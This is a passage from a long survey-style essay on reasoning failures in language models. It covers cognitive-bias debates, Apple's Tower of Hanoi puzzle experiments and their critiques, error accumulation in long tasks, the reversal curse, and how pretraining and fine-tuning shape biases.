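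They also tried a more traditional anchoring test on GPT-3. A typical prompt stated that the Mississippi is longer than 1,000 miles and then asked for its length. GPT-3 often moved its estimate toward the stated figure. Learning from a true statement is reasonable, as Thorstad would insist, but 67% of the time the new estimate matched the stated figure exactly. A river longer than 1,000 miles can't be 1,000 miles long, so the model was misusing the information in those cases. The test had only 14 questions, and on average 41% of the outputs were gibberish, so it is poor evidence of how often this happens.

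Everyday questions like this are closer to the anchoring tests that Knipper and colleagues used. Anyone applying Thorstad's defence to them would have to argue it again for each question, because whether an anchor is relevant depends on the question.

### A bias that Thorstad accepted

Thorstad does not think that every apparent bias can be excused. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), a blog post about an earlier version of his paper, he discussed Talboy and Fuller's results on the disease problem and accepted that there was good evidence for a framing effect in models and that the effect was undesirable. The later manuscript drops this case and lists framing among the biases that still need assessment.

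The concession is sensible, although the larger studies of framing support it better than Talboy and Fuller's few answers do. Framing effects are also harder to excuse than content effects. Someone who turns over the 2 card may be answering a different question from the one the experimenter intended, but GPT-4 changed its choice when the disease problem was reframed, even after calculating that the options were equally good.

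### Other standards

Thorstad judges models by what would count as a bias in a person, but other philosophers think the comparison with people itself leads to mistakes. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two ways of underestimating a model. One is *auxiliary oversight*, which is failing to notice that something other than a lack of ability caused a bad result. For example, Chinchilla did badly when asked to judge complete syllogisms but well when it could choose from a list of conclusions. A researcher who ran only the first test would have concluded that it could barely reason about syllogisms.

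*Mechanistic chauvinism* is denying that a model is competent because its method differs from the one people use. If a model reliably told valid arguments from invalid ones, the fact that no logician would recognise its internal calculation would not be a reason to deny that it could do logic. Millière and Rathkopf recommend supplementing behavioural tests with studies of what happens inside the network. Such studies could also help with Thorstad's cases, because Chinchilla's card choices look the same from outside whether it was weighing probabilities or guessing.

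But these two warnings don't excuse an unfamiliar method that fails. They are about what a model can do, and a model with the right ability can still give wrong answers without a suitable prompt.

Browning and Theunissen (2026), in *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, compare the puzzle with one that social scientists face when they study other cultures. An outsider can look for reasons that make sense of strange behaviour, but can also look too hard and find reasons that aren't there. Browning and Theunissen argue that the pragmatic and pluralist methods social scientists developed for this problem are useful for language models, and help show when it is better to explain behaviour in non-rational terms.

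A non-rational explanation is plausible for some models' preference for whichever option comes first. One could invent a justification, such as that people often list the best option first, but if a model's choice changes whenever the order does, the option's position predicts the choice better than any reason for preferring that option. A non-rational explanation is also plausible for Chinchilla's choices under arbitrary rules, which chance predicts about as well as a theory of rational inquiry does.

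Coherence is a narrower standard. It requires only that beliefs fit together, which avoids much of the argument about how people would have understood a question. In one response to the Monty Hall problem, Llama 2 wrote that switching doors would win and keeping the door would lose, and then concluded that switching made no difference. Those statements conflict whatever the right answer is. However, coherence is a standard for beliefs, so it applies to a model only if the model has beliefs. A program that manipulates symbols without representing anything can produce contradictory sentences without having contradictory beliefs. It is also easy to be coherent and wrong, since false beliefs can be consistent with each other.

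### What the user needed

Suppose an airline asks a model which passenger records to check for missing passports, and the model picks the records most likely to show whether travel and passports go together in general. By Oaksford and Chater's standard, this could be a reasonable way to learn about travellers. But the airline wanted to find violations, and the model's choice would still let through a passenger without a passport.

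Some of the errors that Jones and Steinhardt found also show how a sensible habit can give an unhelpful answer. They asked Codex to write programs whose names described a different calculation from the one requested. For example, a program called "product_plus_2" was supposed to add its inputs. Codex had solved all of these problems without the misleading names, but with them its accuracy fell below 5%, and most of the programs did what the name suggested. Following the name would often be the right prediction, because a program's name is normally a good guide to what it does, but here the instructions stated what the user wanted.

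Jones and Steinhardt also asked Codex to write programs that delete files containing *all* of several listed items. With one or two items, 90% of the programs were correct. With three or more, at least 80% would have deleted files they should have kept, for instance every file containing just the first item. A defender of bounded rationality might call this a shortcut, since checking one item is simpler than checking four, but it is a bad shortcut when the mistake destroys someone's work.

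Thorstad would not necessarily disagree. He thinks bias should be one measure of a model's performance among others, such as accuracy and speed, and that researchers should test models in the settings where people will use them. Finding that a model's reasoning was sound also helps researchers decide how to fix its output. If the model misunderstood the question, stating it more clearly should help, as five examples did with Chinchilla's one-step inferences. If clearer instructions and examples don't help, as with the arbitrary card rules, misunderstanding was probably not the main problem.

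Sometimes the best remedy is to change what the model reports. A model trained on the drug data could give the probability of an interaction instead of only the most likely label. A pharmacist who saw "15%" could decide the risk was high enough to check, even though the model was correct that the drugs probably didn't interact.

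## Experiments that raise the difficulty step by step

Nobody disputes what counts as solving the Tower of Hanoi, whereas people can argue about the right answer to Wason's card task. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of discs on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A short program can check every move.

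Researchers can also adjust the puzzle's size, which helps to separate difficulty from familiarity. A model may do worse on a university exam than on a school test because the exam is harder, or because its topics and wording are rarer in the training data. Adding a disc to the tower makes the solution longer without changing the rules, the wording or the method. The separation is imperfect, because the web probably contains more written-out solutions for three discs than for ten.

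### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known experiment of this kind came from Apple in June 2025, with a revised version that November. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave models the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, and increased the size of each until the models failed:

- In *Checker Jumping*, red and blue checkers stand at opposite ends of a row with one gap between them, and have to swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the gap or jump over one checker of the other colour.
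- In *River Crossing*, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- In *Blocks World*, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

The experiments mainly compared reasoning models with their standard counterparts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested with and without its long chain of thought, and DeepSeek's R1 was compared with the standard model V3. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator replayed the proposed moves, and any illegal move meant failure, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest.

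On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. Reasoning models did better in the middle range. On the largest puzzles both kinds scored close to zero, which Shojaee and colleagues call a collapse. These are the approximate sizes at which it happened, though they varied between models:

| Puzzle | Fewest moves at size *n* | Where accuracy collapsed |
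|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 | 8 discs (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | roughly in proportion to *n* | 30 blocks |

The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed. From there they wrote less, even though most of them had plenty of tokens left. The drop in length was steepest for o3-mini and milder for Claude. The models may have failed to use the available computation, or it may have been sensible to use less of it on puzzles they had little chance of solving.

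Shojaee and colleagues also tried putting a solution method in the prompt for two of the puzzles. They expected following a method to be much easier than finding one, but the models collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it. The result is more informative for the Tower of Hanoi, where the method determines every move. The method for Checker Jumping only described trying each legal move and going back if it led nowhere, so the model still had to search for the solution.

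### A thousand correct moves in a row

To move the largest disc in the Tower of Hanoi, the solver first has to move all the others to the spare peg, and afterwards has to move them back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves needed and adds one. One disc takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, four take 15, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

Suppose a solver gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and one mistake doesn't make another more likely. The chance of finishing eight discs without an error is 0.999<sup>255</sup>, or about 77%. For ten discs it is 0.999<sup>1023</sup>, or about 36%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of discs and levels of accuracy.

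| Discs | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

A solver's score can fall sharply as a puzzle grows even if its ability stays the same, although the word "collapse" suggests that the ability disappears at a certain size. The solver in the 99% column is equally accurate on every move, whatever the size of the tower, yet its score falls from 73% to 8% with three more discs. The drop comes from the scoring, which gives no credit for 254 correct moves out of 255.

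The same arithmetic means that small improvements in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it falls to one half. That length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9%, and 6,931 at 99.99%. The last improvement would hardly be visible on a test of single steps.

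Some of Apple's results fit a constant error rate per move well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disc puzzles, which would require an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At that rate it should solve about 3% of nine-disc puzzles and could easily fail all 25 attempts, which is consistent with the collapse in its accuracy at nine discs.

Claude's results fit a constant error rate less well. With ten discs, its first mistake typically came at around move 100, which suggests an accuracy of about 99% per move. At that rate, it would have solved only 73% of the five-disc puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. It also sometimes went wrong before move 50 with twelve discs, despite getting past move 100 with ten. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both, so the larger tower seems to have made individual moves less reliable.

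River Crossing needs a different explanation. The three-pair version takes only 11 moves, so a solver that gets 99.9% of moves right would finish it 99% of the time. To fail 95% of the time, a solver would have to get about one move in four wrong. Models that fail this puzzle are having trouble finding safe moves rather than keeping up a long run of easy ones.

### Objections and replies

Within days of the paper's release, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that most of the failures came from the design of the experiment. Claude Opus drafted most of the comment.

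One objection was that the answers were too long for the models' output limits. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a full solution with 12 discs but not with 13, and Apple's original experiment included puzzles with more than 12. Models also sometimes cut their answers short on purpose. In one replication, a model's answer described the pattern and added, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

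The token limit can't explain the collapse at eight discs, where a full answer takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well before the limit and suggests that they misjudged how much room they had. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models were making illegal moves, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255. Stopping early to save space wouldn't explain those errors.

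*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection about output length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four discs and often moved discs back and forth without making progress. Limits on output length therefore explain little of the collapse, although errors can still accumulate over the 255 moves that eight discs require, even when the solution is requested in short stages.

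Lawsen's second objection was correct. Apple had included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. These puzzles have no solution, but Apple had counted the models' answers as failures. The revised paper leaves them out. Shojaee and colleagues maintain that this doesn't affect their conclusion, because the models had already failed with three pairs.

The replication weakens that reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four. A boat for four allows a simple routine in which two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and no actor ever leaves their agent. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are far fewer safe ways across. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to the relative difficulty of different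 puzzles, as Lawsen also argued.

Lawsen's remaining objection was that models could write a program instead of a list of moves. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 usually produced a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs in under 5,000 tokens when asked for one, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give precise figures. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are well known and probably in the training data. They compare the objection to a student's complaint about having to do integrals by hand when software could do them.

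Both sides have a point, because the two tests measure different things. Writing the program shows that a model can state the method, perhaps from memory, while listing the moves shows whether it can carry out a long series of steps without help. This makes Apple's result with the algorithm in the prompt less surprising. If the models could already state the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, repeating it in the prompt would not reduce their mistakes in carrying it out.

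In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues also respond to the argument about accumulating errors. They ran R1 at a temperature of zero, so that the software always chose the most probable token. R1 still collapsed, one disc earlier than before. Unlucky token choices were therefore not the main cause. But the most probable token can also be wrong, and a longer solution has more places for such errors.

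### How the errors accumulate

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) studied this accumulation in eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. In its version of the Tower of Hanoi, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had to list the first moves for ten discs. The prompt included a rule that determined each move, and random labels on the discs prevented the models from reciting a known solution. Accuracy collapsed as the list grew, much as in Apple's experiment.

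Raju and Netrapalli found that the simple formula for independent errors fits such data badly. They propose that small errors build up in attention, the part of the network that picks out relevant earlier tokens. The model gives a wrong token once the total error passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of directions in which an error could plausibly go. With two such directions, it reduces to

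accuracy = 1 − e<sup>−1/(*rc*²)</sup>

where *c* is the length of the task. As an illustration, suppose *r* is set so that the formula gives 77% for 255 moves, the same as the solver who gets 99.9% of moves right. It then gives almost 100% for 127 moves and 9% for 1,023, where independent errors would give 88% and 36%. The scores stay near perfect for longer and then fall faster, which looks more like a collapse even though no ability suddenly disappears.

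The formula fits most of the tasks well, but a version with a different assumption about how errors build up fits about equally well, so the fit doesn't prove that attention is the cause. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the prompt made the model follow one fixed procedure. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

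If long solutions fail because errors accumulate, doing each move separately should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this approach to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training. In each call, they gave it the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position. Their software threw out answers that were badly formatted or too long, and repeated the question until one answer was three votes ahead of any other.

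Voting can remove nearly all errors when they are independent. If a model is wrong once in a thousand times, the chance that a wrong answer gets three votes ahead first is (0.001/0.999)³, or about one in a billion. A solution of a million moves would then have a 99.9% chance of being perfect. Meyerson and colleagues also found that when other software kept track of the position, the error rate for single moves hardly changed as they added discs, at least in the models they tested.

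As with the puzzle about Alice's brother, voting can't correct a mistake that a model makes most of the time. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such mistakes in Checker Jumping, again with the strategy in the prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most moves, but were wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. Different models had trouble with different moves, which suggests that the puzzle was not the only cause.

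The two puzzles therefore show two kinds of systematic failure. In the Tower of Hanoi, failure becomes predictable as the task gets longer, even if each slip is random. In Checker Jumping, the individual mistakes also recur. Pushkin and Abbé reduced these recurring mistakes by having the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, so that it could detect moves that caused trouble later. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. The models in Apple's study had collapsed at 24 moves, but they did not use this method.

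### Newer models

The same collapse also appears in later models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and three others on nine adjustable puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain size. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and a model that did well on one kind of puzzle did not necessarily do well on another.

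Utsho and colleagues take the sudden drops as a sign of brittle shortcuts, because they assume that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually. But a sharp drop can't distinguish a shortcut from a sound method carried out imperfectly. As they point out themselves, the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi doubles with every disc, so a solver with a fixed chance of error on each move will also show a sharp collapse. The variation between puzzles is better evidence, since it suggests that the models lack a skill that carries over from one puzzle to another.

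The fall in reasoning effort may be less general than the collapse in accuracy. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded at Blocks World, and the number of reasoning tokens it used grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan. Its effort could still fall on puzzles it can't solve, since the models Apple tested also wrote more as puzzles got harder, until they neared their limit.

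All these models date from 2025, so the results don't show where the strongest models of late 2026 would fail. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus describes "intellectual whiplash" at reading about the collapse and then about gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The two results are compatible, because a model writing a proof can repair a faulty step before submitting the proof, and a good proof may need far fewer steps than moving a tower of ten discs.

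### Multiplication as a graph of steps

Much of this dispute had already taken place over multiplication. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) represented long multiplication as a graph in which each point holds an intermediate result and lines connect it to the results it depends on. To multiply 7 by 49, for example, the solver works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then works out 7 × 4 = 28 and adds the 6 to get 34, so the answer is 343. Longer numbers produce a larger graph, with more results to track and more steps that an early mistake can spoil.

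GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. To test whether more examples would help, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. It still failed on them when trained on worked solutions instead of answers alone, or when training continued long after its scores had stopped improving, at a cost of up to $50,000 per run.

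Dziri and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that errors accumulate, which they show can make the chance of success fall exponentially as the graph grows. The other is that the models match pieces of a problem to pieces they have seen before. GPT-3's success was linked to how often parts of a problem's graph had appeared in its training examples. The models also learned partial shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and its first digit is closely related to their first digits, so a wrong answer could still begin and end correctly.

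The overlap with training examples is good evidence that GPT-3 was matching problems to those examples, because the researchers knew which examples they had trained it on. It is weaker evidence about transformers in general. Dziri and colleagues suggested that transformers might be inherently limited on such problems, but later results count against the stronger versions of that claim.

Partly correct answers are still common in small models. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) had five small models answer multiplication problems without writing out steps. Qwen3.5-2B solved only 26.5% of problems with two three-digit numbers, but across the whole test its answers were off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the right parity 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% by chance. Models from the Llama and Gemma families did not show this pattern,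 so it is not a general feature of how transformers multiply.

Larger models now score far higher than models did in 2023. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now solve more than 90% of three-digit problems without writing any steps, although even the leading models still can't solve five-digit problems this way. Models can handle more digits when they write out their reasoning, but in tests for *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

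Training methods have changed too. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 to reproduce correct text, while developers of reasoning models also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), adding reinforcement learning raised models' accuracy on multiplication from nearly 0% to 100%, even when only a tenth of the earlier training examples had shown the steps. Before that stage, the models had mostly learned to give short answers without showing steps. But each experiment used numbers of a single length, so it didn't test whether the models could solve larger problems than those they were trained on, as GPT-3 had failed to do.

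When Raju and Netrapalli asked reasoning models to multiply 7,869 by longer and longer numbers, accuracy still fell, following the curve their formula predicts. They then told Gemini 2.5 Flash to write each number as a polynomial, which labels each digit with its place. For example, 343 becomes 3*x*² + 4*x* + 3. With this prompt, Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary one. At least some of Flash's errors had come from losing track of which digit belonged where, and the new prompt reduced those errors without any change to the network.

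## Failures predicted from training

Researchers who find an error in a finished model usually have to guess its cause, because developers rarely publish their training data. Others train a small model on data they fully control, or predict which errors a training method should produce and then look for them. If the predicted errors appear, that is better evidence of their cause than an explanation devised afterwards.

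### A model that fails the easiest puzzle

The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four grid with fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small language model from scratch to solve it. A conventional program first solved a million randomly scrambled boards. Each game was a sequence of sixteen tokens for the starting board, one token for each tile that moved, and a full stop once the puzzle was solved. The model learned to predict the next token in those solutions.

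Bhatia then tried 3,000 new random boards. The model made exactly the same moves as the program on 2,996 of them, solved two more with different moves and failed on the other two. It can't have memorised the answers, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements.

The model failed, however, on a board one move from being solved, where it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that was stuck. It also failed on an already solved board, where it only had to write the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

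The training data explain this. Only about one random starting board in three million is within twenty moves of the solution, so a training set of a million games probably had none that started that close. The training data did include nearly solved boards near the end of each solution, and in test games the model almost always made the last move correctly. But in training, those boards always came after a long list of moves, never at the start of a game.

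People learn easy puzzles before hard ones, so a tester who saw the model solve hard boards would naturally assume it could solve easy ones. More tests on random boards would not have corrected that assumption.

### Facts learned in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports GPT-4's failure to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, Tom Cruise. Questions about celebrities can't show why a model fails, because outsiders don't know how often each name appears in its training data, or in what order. The team therefore used invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time".

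They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these facts, which means that they continued its training on a small set of new text. In one group of 30 facts the name always came before the description, and in another group of 30 the description always came first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. These are the results for the largest version of GPT-3:

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
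|---|---|---|
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

When the model had learned a fact with the name first and was then given the description, it gave the right name no more probability than a random name from the list. Larger models did no better. Training on more facts didn't help, and neither did adding facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that facts can be reversed.

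The effect was weaker for real people. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. It could name the child in only 33% of those pairs, even with ten attempts at each. The paper compares 79% with 33%, which understates the gap because the 33% covers only pairs in which GPT-4 had named the parent correctly. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, but Llama models without such training were also much better at naming parents than children.

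Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation based on how training works. Training adjusts the network's weights to make each token more likely after the tokens that come before it. Training on a sentence that begins with Daphne Barrington's name and ends with the title of her film makes the title more likely after the name. The network never has to predict the name from the title, so training doesn't strengthen the link in that direction.

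When the fact was in the prompt, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it correctly at least 96% of the time. The network can find the title in the prompt and copy the name next to it, so it doesn't need a stored link from the title to the name. The models could therefore infer "B is A" from "A is B" in the prompt, but training on "A is B" had not enabled them to answer the reverse question.

If this explanation is right, changing what a model is trained to predict should reduce the problem, and it does. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text twice, once as written and once backwards with the names left intact. These models did far better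 on reversed questions.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared several remedies of this kind. The remedies worked only when training made the model predict the answer to the reversed question. The networks also seemed to store the two directions separately. A model that answers both questions may therefore have learned two one-way links instead of a single fact that it can use in either direction.

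A fair test must also use facts that can be reversed. "Maria is a doctor" does not make Maria the general answer to "Who is a doctor?", so a model that swapped the two halves of every sentence would make new mistakes. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the task by pairs of relations that imply each other, such as parent and child.

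### Facts that models store but don't recall

Newer models also do worse on reversed questions, but by a much smaller margin. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google Research tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They wanted to know whether a model that gets a fact wrong never stored it or stored it but failed to retrieve it.

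The researchers tested whether a model had stored a fact by showing it the Wikipedia passage up to just before the answer. The model then either continued the passage or answered a question about it. A fact counted as *encoded* if the model was right more than half the time on either task. It counted as *known* if the model, without the passage, was right more than half the time on each of four questions, two in each direction.

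The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them. When the models could reason before answering, the share they failed to recall fell to 11% or 12%.

Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from these definitions. If a model has a 90% chance of passing any test of a fact, and the results are independent, it will pass at least one of two tests 99% of the time but all four of another set only 66% of the time. It would seem to have stored nearly every fact but be unable to recall a third of them, even though the tests were equally hard. In practice, results for the same fact are correlated, so the distortion is smaller, but the figures probably still exaggerate how much the models were unable to recall.

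Comparing the two directions avoids this problem because the same rule applies to both. When GPT-5 answered without reasoning first, it recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts if the question followed the order of the article, and 74% if the question reversed it. Reasoning cut this difference from 9 points to 2.

On multiple-choice questions, the reversed versions were no harder than the others. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in one. The result is also compatible with the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found, because multiple-choice options include the answer. Given a question about who first played at the Boardwalk, a model that had stored only the link from Oasis to the club could check each band listed and find the one that fits.

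Checking candidates may also be one reason why reasoning helps. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those it hadn't encoded. These errors shrink with effort, as we would expect if they came from saving effort. GPT-3's failure on the invented facts differs because the model had no trace of the reverse link to retrieve.

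### Answers that sound likely

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) made their predictions before running their tests. They reasoned that a system trained to predict internet text should do better on tasks that are common in that text. It should also do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if a fixed procedure determines the answer, so its likelihood should not matter.

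One task was to decode a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". A shift of three is also common because Julius Caesar used it, and a shift of one is the simplest example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two. Since two is between one and three, the difficulty of counting along the alphabet can't explain the much lower score.

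The same pattern appeared in other pairs of tasks. These are some of GPT-4's scores:

| Common task | Score | Comparison task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
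| Sort numbers from high to low | 80% | Sort numbers from low to high | 82% |

The numbers in the last row are a useful check. In a large public collection of web text, alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. Ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often, and GPT-4 did about equally well on both.

GPT-4 was also more accurate when the answer was a likely sentence. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of jumbled ones. It tended to change odd sentences into more likely ones. When the correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 changed the last word to "own".

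McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why a text predictor would lean towards likely answers. For a given coded text,

P(message | code) is proportional to P(code | message) × P(message)

P(code | message) measures how well a message fits the code, and P(message) is how likely the message is as text. P(message) makes no difference to a perfect decoder, because only the correct message fits the code. But when a decoder is imperfect, several messages seem to fit to some degree, so its choice also depends on how likely each one is as text.

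Suppose a model decoding "bjy", the code for "owl", assigns that code a probability of 95% if the word is "owl" and, mistakenly, 1% if it is "own". If "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" at the end of this sentence, the odds in favour of "own" are 0.01 × 1,000 to 0.95, or more than ten to one. A model that decoded more accurately might assign the code a probability of only 0.01% if the word is "own". The odds would then be 0.1 to 0.95, and the model would correctly choose "owl".

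The rule also implies that a model with a weaker grasp of the cipher will rely more on familiar text. With a shift of 10, GPT-4 sometimes produced famous lines unrelated to the code, including the start of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" soliloquy. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models behave like a system that carries out this calculation, not that they carry it out themselves.

The evidence is less direct than Bhatia's because McCoy and colleagues had to substitute public web text for GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three than with a shift of 13, which doesn't quite fit the prediction because 13 is by far the most common shift in that text. Even so, a prediction that holds for so many unrelated tasks is unlikely to be right by chance.

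*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on the reasoning model o1-preview. The model had almost no trouble with the rare tasks, joining the second letters of words correctly 99.9% of the time. The difference between common and rare tasks returned only in harder versions, such as sorting words that all begin with the same letter.

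Reasoning did less to remove the preference for likely answers. On the cipher, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, a gap about as wide as GPT-4's. o1-preview also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the preference affects the steps the model writes and perhaps also its choice between lines of reasoning. If so, a longer chain of thought gives the model more chances to correct errors but does not remove the preference.

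### Where cognitive biases come from

Developers usually train a chatbot in at least two stages. Pretraining teaches the network to predict a very large amount of text, and fine-tuning teaches it to follow instructions. Framing effects and other cognitive biases could come from either stage. To separate their effects, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky swapped the instruction data used to fine-tune two models (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025).

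One study took two openly available pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's. It repeated each combination three times, changing only the random seed, and measured 32 biases, 30 of them with the tests by Malberg and colleagues. If the instruction data cause the biases, models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar scores. If pretraining causes them, models that share a pretrained network should have similar scores.

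Pretraining mattered more than instruction data. With the models grouped by pretrained network, the average distance between bias scores was 12% larger across groups than within them. The difference was 4% with the models grouped by instruction data and 1% with them grouped at random. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

Fine-tuning still helped to bring the biases out. One test measured belief bias, the preference for believable conclusions that Chinchilla had shown on syllogisms. Before fine-tuning, both models had bias scores close to zero on valid arguments. Afterwards T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32, a bias in the opposite direction. When the team swapped the instruction data, most versions of each model were biased in the same direction as the original. Pretraining seems to have determined the direction of each model's bias, though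 the bias hardly showed until fine-tuning.

OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in the text they learned from, so an effect attributed to "pretraining" could come from any of these. Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike in design, which makes the text a more plausible cause. Training the same network from scratch on different text would test this directly, but Itzhak and colleagues considered it too expensive.

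In their experiments, fine-tuning the same network again with different random settings sometimes raised a bias score from near zero to a much higher value. A single finished model's score on one bias therefore partly reflects chance in its training.

### How the design favours early text

Some biases exist before training. Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each token draw information only from itself and the tokens before it. The network repeats this step in many layers, each using the previous layer's output.

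A text of three tokens is enough to show the effect. Suppose that in every layer each token draws equally on everything it is allowed to use. The third token's information then comes from these sources:

| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
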